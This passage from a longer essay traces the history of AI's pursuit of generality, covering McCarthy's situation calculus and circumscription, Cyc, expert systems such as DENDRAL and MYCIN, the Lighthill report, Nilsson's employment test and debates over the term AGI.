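The third step, universal generalisation, goes beyond what Prolog allows. A Prolog program that used the definition of "sterile" directly would need another part of the program to generate the bacteria's names, and could sterilise the container only by killing each bacterium individually. It could not discover canning or explain why canning works. McCarthy had the same complaint about the rule-based expert systems of the time. He accepted that most daily activity seems to need only reasoning about particular things, so his argument is more about understanding and inventing methods than about everyday activity.

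### Moving a block

Facts about what actions do were to be especially prominent in the database. To state them, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes devised the situation calculus in the 1960s. A situation, s, is the state of the world at a moment, and result(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e occurs in s. One axiom about moving blocks is:

∀x l s. clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x) ⊃ loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l

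Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⊃ means "implies". The location of x in situation s is loc(x, s). The formula means that for every block x, location l and situation s, if the top of x is clear, l is clear and x is not too heavy, then moving x to l leaves x at l.

**The frame problem.** The axiom gives the new location of x but not the colour of x, or the location of any other block. Without such information, a program can't plan a second step, because it can't tell whether the conditions for that step still hold. One can add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged:

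∀x y l s. color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)

Under one of McCarthy's frame axioms, moving any x leaves the colour of every y unchanged. He wrote four such axioms for two actions, moving and painting, and two features, location and colour. At one axiom for each pair, a hundred actions and a hundred features would need ten thousand. A fixed list of that length could be finished, but people would keep adding to a common sense database, and each new feature would mean going back to every action, so no description of an action would ever be complete.

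**The qualification problem.** The conditions in the block axiom are incomplete too. The block might be glued to the table, for instance. McCarthy's example was the axiom that birds can fly. Penguins and dead birds can't. A careful author might list those exceptions but is unlikely to think of birds with their feet encased in concrete, and one can go on inventing exceptions indefinitely.

His remedy for both problems was a form of nonmonotonic reasoning called circumscription. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In nonmonotonic reasoning, a new fact can lead a program to withdraw one. The block axiom becomes:

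∀x l s. ¬ab(aspect3(x, l, s)) ⊃ loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l

The symbol ab stands for "abnormal", and aspect3(x, l, s) labels one respect in which things can be abnormal, namely whatever might stop x from moving to l. So x ends up at l unless something is abnormal in that respect. Each exception is a separate sentence, such as tooheavy(x) ⊃ ab(aspect3(x, l, s)). Someone who later thinks of another obstacle, such as glue, can add a sentence for it without changing the axiom.

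Circumscription then makes the set of abnormal things as small as the known facts allow. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy compared this to minimisation elsewhere in mathematics. If the program's facts don't imply that the block is stuck, it concludes that the block will move. It withdraws the conclusion if it is later told about the glue.

The frame problem gets the same treatment:

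∀x e s. ¬ab(aspect1(x, e, s)) ⊃ loc(x, result(e, s)) = loc(x, s)

∀x l s. ab(aspect1(x, move(x, l), s))

The first line means that everything stays where it is after any event unless something is abnormal in aspect 1. The second makes moving x abnormal in aspect 1 for x itself. Nothing makes painting abnormal in aspect 1, so the program concludes, without a separate axiom about painting and location, that a painted block stays where it is.

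This is close to what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker, because adding a sentence can now improve the program. But Vladimir Lifschitz showed in 1985 that circumscription itself needed improvement, and the situation calculus did not cover continuous or simultaneous events. The general-purpose theorem provers of 1969 had also been too slow to use the situation calculus, because they could not control their search. Above all, McCarthy found that whenever he settled on some axioms, he could think of situations in which they didn't apply.

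### No most general context

That last difficulty remains even when axioms are written carefully. Given the sentence "The book is on the table", a critic can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before "on" makes sense there, and whether centrifugal force counts. An axiom that answers these questions will be too long for ordinary use, and a determined critic will find another question. McCarthy concluded that "there simply isn't a most general context."

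McCarthy proposed to make contexts part of the logic. A sentence p in a computer's memory would be short for holds(p, C), meaning that p is true in context C. Watson is a doctor in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, but might be a baritone psychologist in an opera about the history of psychology. Facts would carry over to narrower contexts unless someone had stated an exception, and would carry over tentatively to wider ones. For example, the rule that birds fly depends on there being an atmosphere, which a wider context might lack. A program could then use short axioms for everyday purposes and move to a wider context only when it had to. McCarthy called these ideas "unpleasantly vague", but said they were much more than he could have said in 1971.

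### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project, the largest attempt at a common sense database, in 1984. His team wrote down things that textbooks and encyclopedias leave out because everyone knows them. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The team grouped the assertions into "microtheories", each valid in its own setting, much like McCarthy's contexts.

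Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that the project produced 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) cites a lower estimate from Paulheim of $120 million, or about $5.71 per statement. Extracting a statement automatically from Wikipedia cost one or two cents, but such statements are mostly encyclopedic facts, not the unwritten ones Lenat wanted.

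Cyc produced some inferences of the kind McCarthy had in mind. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a finance trial in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other from an organisational chart showing that they had sat next to each other years before. Presumably nobody had entered the fact about neighbours in order to catch insider dealing. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, also reported that Cyc could reason in real time in a logic even more expressive than the one McCarthy used for canning.

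It is hard to say how well Cyc worked overall. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so other researchers could not learn from its successes or mistakes. Liu finds no evidence that it had general intelligence. Cyc also never became a resource that any program could consult. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) notes that Cyc's owners restricted access and that the open version contained only a small fraction of its knowledge.

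Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, think there is a more basic problem than access. Having many common sense facts is not the same as having common sense, by which they mean the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for ordinary practical goals. A system like Cyc works as a "fancy calculator", because a person chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. Bar-Hillel had raised the same objection, about picking the relevant facts, six decades earlier. McCarthy had deliberately set that problem aside. He and Hayes distinguished the epistemological problem, having facts that imply the right strategy, from the heuristic problem, finding that strategy, and he thought generality was easier to study through the first. Cyc's history suggests that solving much of the epistemological problem does not make the heuristic one easy to solve,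 but it doesn't prove this, because without an evaluation nobody outside the company can tell which of the two held Cyc back.

### Language models

In the 1987 text, McCarthy wrote that he might be discouraged from pursuing common sense in logic if nonlogical approaches were having significant success in achieving generality, but he did not think they were. He mentioned the idea that knowledge might consist only of examples, with strong mechanisms of analogy and similarity to extend their use, and wished its supporters "good fortune in formulating precise proposals". In the 2007 interview, four years before his death, he still considered the representation of common sense unsolved or only partly solved. He cited neural networks as an approach that had attracted money and propaganda without leading quickly to human-level intelligence.

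Large language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, without axioms about blocks or birds. By late 2026, one general-purpose model can plan a trip, explain a joke, write software and prove theorems, and nobody has to rewrite it between tasks. Users tell it facts and wishes in plain English, as they were meant to with the Advice Taker, and don't need to know how it works. Other programs can consult it for everyday knowledge. In breadth, these models are clearly the significant nonlogical success that McCarthy said might discourage him.

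It is harder to show that the models have common sense as McCarthy meant it. The Winograd schema challenge was designed to test for it. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a program has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Chaudhri and colleagues point out that programs came to do well on the test without the explicit common sense it was supposed to require. They take this as a failure of the test. It could equally mean that the ability doesn't require explicit knowledge, and the breadth of current models makes this reading more plausible than it was when programs could do little besides pass the test.

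A better test would be whether a model can use one fact, such as the one about colliding objects, in many ways. Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. One error by an early model reveals little about the models of 2026, but McCarthy wanted declarative knowledge to prevent exactly this kind of failure. High scores on separate questions don't rule it out, since each question may require using a fact in only one way. High scores also don't show that a model will recall a fact when nobody has asked about it, the part of common sense that Brachman and Levesque considered most neglected.

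Inspecting the model doesn't easily settle the matter either, because its knowledge is mostly implicit. Chaudhri and colleagues, many of whom have spent their careers on explicit knowledge, stress that it is hard to guarantee how and when a model will use its knowledge. In a logical database, one could find the sentence about collisions and check it, and a single correction would apply to every program that relies on it. A user can also correct a language model in conversation, but this normally doesn't change the model itself, so the next user may meet the same mistake.

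## Specialised programs, the complaint against them and the term AGI, 1969 to 2026

By the time McCarthy gave his Turing Award lecture, much of the field was moving, for good reasons, toward programs that did one thing well.

### Why researchers specialised

The main reason was the combinatorial explosion, the enormous growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. There are 8 possible structures for a molecule with four carbon atoms, one nitrogen atom, no rings and as much hydrogen as the other atoms can hold. With ten carbon atoms instead of four, there are 1,238. Adding one oxygen atom to the four-carbon molecule raises the number from 8 to 50.

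These counts come from work on DENDRAL, a Stanford program that dates from 1965. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records how common fragments of each weight are. DENDRAL tried to infer a molecule's structure from that record. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explained why the most general version was too slow. One part of the program listed every chemically plausible structure, which produced too many candidates. Another part used the general theory of mass spectrometry to predict each candidate's spectrum and compare it with the real one, which took too long per candidate.

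To fix this, they used the spectrum while building the list. A cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms weighs 59 units, so if the spectrum shows nothing at 59, the program can drop every structure built from that cluster. The amino acid threonine has 1,758 possible structures. Rules about chemical stability cut these to 238, and checks against the spectrum left 2, with the right one ranked first. The program did less well on leucine, leaving 288 candidates with the right one tied for second.

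Feigenbaum and colleagues also tried consulting the general theory at every step. This failed, partly because it was slow and partly because the theory mostly covered the ends of a molecule, while the program built from the centre outward. For the amine family, they estimated that specialised rules made the program up to 30,000 times faster than it was with its most general methods. But because it relied on such rules, DENDRAL matched the best human chemists on only a few families of molecules and performed "as a novice, or worse" on the rest of chemistry.

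Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, drew the general lesson that "in the knowledge is the power". By this he meant that a program's success came mainly from what it knew about its subject and only secondarily from its method of inference. He thought the same was true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. The 30,000-fold difference is strong evidence for the lesson, because it comes from comparing two ways of solving the same problems within one program. The comparison with people is weaker, because a chess master who knows no algebra can still learn some, drive and cook, while DENDRAL could do none of these.

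Sponsors also pushed AI research towards specialised programs. In late 1969 the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which stopped the Defense Department, the main American funder of AI, from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Medical agencies had their own needs, and by 1977 the National Institutes of Health was helping to fund Feigenbaum's work.

### MYCIN

The best-known product of this approach was MYCIN, a Stanford expert system of the 1970s that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. An expert system applies a specialist's rules within one domain. Physicians answered questions about the patient's age and sex, the suspected bacteria, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and MYCIN then recommended antibiotics. They typed single words or stock phrases, so the program did not have to process free English.

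Each of MYCIN's rules had a pattern and an action. When the pattern matched the facts collected so far, the program carried out the action, such as drawing a conclusion or asking another question. It attached a measure of uncertainty to its diagnoses and could explain its reasoning, so a physician could decide whether to accept the advice. McCarthy (1983) reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched specialists in bacterial diseases who worked under the same conditions.

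MYCIN was also partly reusable. Feigenbaum's group took out the rules about infections and used what was left to build PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease. They derived 55 new rules from 100 cases. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the expert roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the diagnoses had to match. The work took under fifty hours of the expert's time and under ten person-weeks of the engineers' time.

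PUFF reused MYCIN's inference engine, applying the General Problem Solver's separation of method from subject matter with more success than the first time. But Feigenbaum considered the engine less important than the knowledge, and MYCIN's rules about infections were no use in PUFF, which dealt with lung disease.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) consists of his survey and four replies.

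Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two that he called building robots. It included programs that solved puzzles or stacked imaginary blocks. He found respectable progress in the first two categories, though less than hoped, and very little in the third. In all three categories, he concluded, programs succeeded only when their designers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. DENDRAL was his model of success. General methods ran into the combinatorial explosion, and a general-purpose program that could solve problems as people do seemed "as remote as ever". He added that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect such a program, able to learn and manage a large store of knowledge, before the year 2000.

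The survey badly damaged British AI. According to the overview that now accompanies the survey, the academic establishment and the council lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme, on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", came only in September 1982.

McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected mainly that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's central activity, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving independently of applications and of brains. Lighthill had judged the bridge category only by what it contributed to the other two. McCarthy also pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a triumph of conventional engineering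 over AI. McCarthy answered that such systems had radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy conceded that much AI work had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper that explains little about how the program did it. He also thought that general schemes such as GPS had fallen short of their inventors' hopes, but that one would probably prove adequate eventually.

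Lighthill and McCarthy agreed more than their tone suggests, since neither could name a general program that worked on hard problems. Lighthill's doubts about progress in the twentieth century proved right, and his evidence gave anyone who wanted results in the 1970s a good reason to specialise, but it didn't justify giving up the study of generality. McCarthy thought the need for so much hand-written knowledge was itself the problem researchers should be working on.

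### What MYCIN did not know

Ten years later McCarthy used MYCIN as his example of what specialised programs lacked. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. In a sense it did not represent patients either. MYCIN asked about the patient at hand but could not compare one patient with another, so it would have been hard to modify the program to learn from experience.

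MYCIN also made no prognosis. It could not predict when a patient might go home, or answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" Its rules went directly from facts about the patient to a recommended treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what the treatments would do, but the program contained only their conclusions.

In one of McCarthy's examples, a physician reports cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss first. MYCIN could not represent two processes going on at once or detect that a case was beyond its abilities. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't detect when they have reached their limits.

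McCarthy's remedy was common sense knowledge, stated so that a program could use it for many purposes, together with nonmonotonic reasoning. An improved MYCIN might need to know that a patient won't take foul-tasting medicine unless convinced it is necessary, or that Dr Smith knows about cholera because they specialise in tropical medicine.

McCarthy's complaint, which is sometimes overstated, covered only "some" expert systems, as his title says. He accepted that MYCIN did reasonably well when its user had common sense and understood its limits, since a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. Chess programs needed no common sense. MYCIN never went into routine use, but the experts McCarthy asked disagreed about why. Some thought it only needed a way to keep up with new discoveries, such as the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, and others thought it was nowhere near safe.

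### From performance programs to paid jobs

Nils Nilsson, who had led AI research at Stanford, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) that the field had begun with the goal of general, humanlike problem solving and then shifted its emphasis to "performance programs", which were highly competent in limited areas. He wanted to keep these programs and expected a new generation of general programs to use them as tools, much as people do.

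That fairly describes the AI agents of 2026, which call on calculators, search engines and theorem provers. But Nilsson also thought the transition was already beginning in 1995, and his own 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, give evidence against this. They list some twenty techniques in wide use, from neural networks to theorem proving, and then state that "little work is being done" toward human-level AI. Another slide shows AI's progress as a person growing younger, from a forty-year-old diagnostician in 1970 to a twenty-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005 and a ten-year-old child at some unknown date.

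Minsky, one of the four people who wrote the Dartmouth proposal, made a harsher complaint in 2004 with Push Singh and Aaron Sloman. They wrote that most researchers had "retreated" from the aim of building a machine with common sense. Each had developed a technique that handled one class of problem well and almost everything else badly, and many hoped that their own technique would eventually replace the others. The three thought that no single method would ever be best, and that the field lacked a way to combine methods so that a machine stuck with one could detect this and switch to another.

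They proposed a test bed: a simulated world in which characters play with blocks, as children do. A child building a tower has to think about what will fall, what is within reach, what another child wants and whether to help or knock the tower down. Sloman suggested grading progress by small scenes. In an easy one, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box. In a harder one, the person refuses to climb because the rungs are loose, and can explain why.

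Nilsson returned to the subject in 2005 and proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can perform acceptably. He reasoned that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the work that people do for pay. To colleagues who might find the test far too hard, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample of 22 jobs, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher and marriage counsellor.

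Like the Dartmouth conjecture, the fraction alone does not require any single machine to be general, since a thousand special-purpose machines could do a thousand jobs. Nilsson saw this and asked for "general-purpose, educable systems" that would start with a limited set of built-in abilities and could learn any of the jobs.

The closest thing to Nilsson's test in use today is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They give AI agents real paid freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Because the same agent attempts every project, the index measures what Nilsson cared about better than a count of automated jobs does.

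However, it covers much less than his list. At least eight of the 22 jobs are manual, among them roofer's helper, home health aide and small engine repairer, and can't be done as remote projects. Several others, such as security guard, depend on being in a particular place. Jobs also involve more than freelance projects do. A receptionist or a lodging manager has to deal with whatever comes up, remember last month's problems and learn how their employer likes things done. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a delivery, so the index provides little evidence about whether an agent can learn a job over time. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that machines can do 41.3% of jobs, or even of remote ones.

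### A new name

Mark Gubrud defined AGI in a 1997 article in which he warned that future technologies could endanger international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud was not urging AI researchers to change course, and few of them noticed the article.

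The term spread from a second coinage. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

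Goertzel had two objections to "strong AI", the main rival to the term "AGI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for a program like Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

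Proponents of AGI soon linked the new term to AI's early goals. Underline's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a page that invites readers to join the AGI research community, describes mainstream AI as having turned to "domain-dependent and problem-specific solutions" and calls for "returning to the original goals of the field". Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, say more mildly that their goal "echoes" that of AI's early years, after which the field "largely settled" for narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or domain. They adopted Nilsson's employment goal.

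### Was it a return?

Good evidence supports the claim. Simon's 1957 forecast covered the whole range of problems that people work on, and in 1975 Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action as having the same scope as human action. Lighthill, a critic of the field, called a general-purpose program "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity". Minsky, who had been at Dartmouth, believed that his colleagues had retreated from that goal. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise explains the popularity of the term AGI as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue and an attempt to return to the original goal.

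AGI was not a return for everyone, because some researchers had never abandoned the goal. Work on Soar and Cyc began in the 1980s, and McCarthy worked on common sense for decades. Adams and colleagues acknowledge a "steady stream" of researchers who had pursued the goal since the 1950s. In 1983 McCarthy described common sense as a popular topic, though he thought far too few people were working on it. The promoters of AGI made the goal prominent again and gave it a conference and a name, but research on it had continued all along.

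The claim to revive the field's "original" goal is sound only for the ambition the founders shared, which was to match the breadth of human intelligence. Newell and Simon had sought generality in a single method and McCarthy in knowledge, while by 2004 Minsky wanted many methods and rejected the search for a single best one. Anyone returning to the founders' goal would have to choose among these approaches, and the choice would determine what to build.

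Definitions of AGI have also drifted from the Dartmouth proposal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Simon came close to this in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but this was a forecast, not a definition of intelligence. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" AGI and concentrates on nonphysical tasks. Mitchell observes that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became clear how badly machines handled objects. In 1970 Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, so on this point the modern goal is narrower than the old one.

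Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term appeared, remembers it as "a pejorative". It divided researchers into those who did meaningful work and those who supposedly wasted their time on limited problems, though work on some of those problems later helped everyone. The history of language models supports her. Google researchers introduced their basic design, the transformer, in 2017, mainly to improve machine translation, which Lighthill had called the most notorious disappointment. It took companies with broader ambitions to turn that design into general-purpose systems, so the result depended on both kinds of researcher.

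The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. This is a good argument against a single quantity of intelligence that solves everything. But some systems can still have a broader range of abilities than others, which is all that Nilsson's test requires and all that Goertzel claims for "general".

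*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should drop AGI as its guiding goal. According to the paper, the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. It says the term also makes bad science easier, because researchers can't test progress toward an unspecified goal. The term hides value judgements about which abilities matter, and it lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. The paper recommends that the field pursue several specific goals at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

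The definitions above support the first of these charges. Gubrud, Nilsson, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would disagree about whether a system that can write a legal brief but can't wash a dish counts as AGI. The case against breadth itself is weaker, because general-purpose models have produced results since 2025, above all in mathematics, that decades of specialised programs had not. Aiming for broad systems has therefore been productive even without an agreed definition. A researcher can accept the paper's demand for specific goals and still aim at generality by stating which tasks the system should cover, whether one system must do them all, and how much anyone may modify it between tasks.
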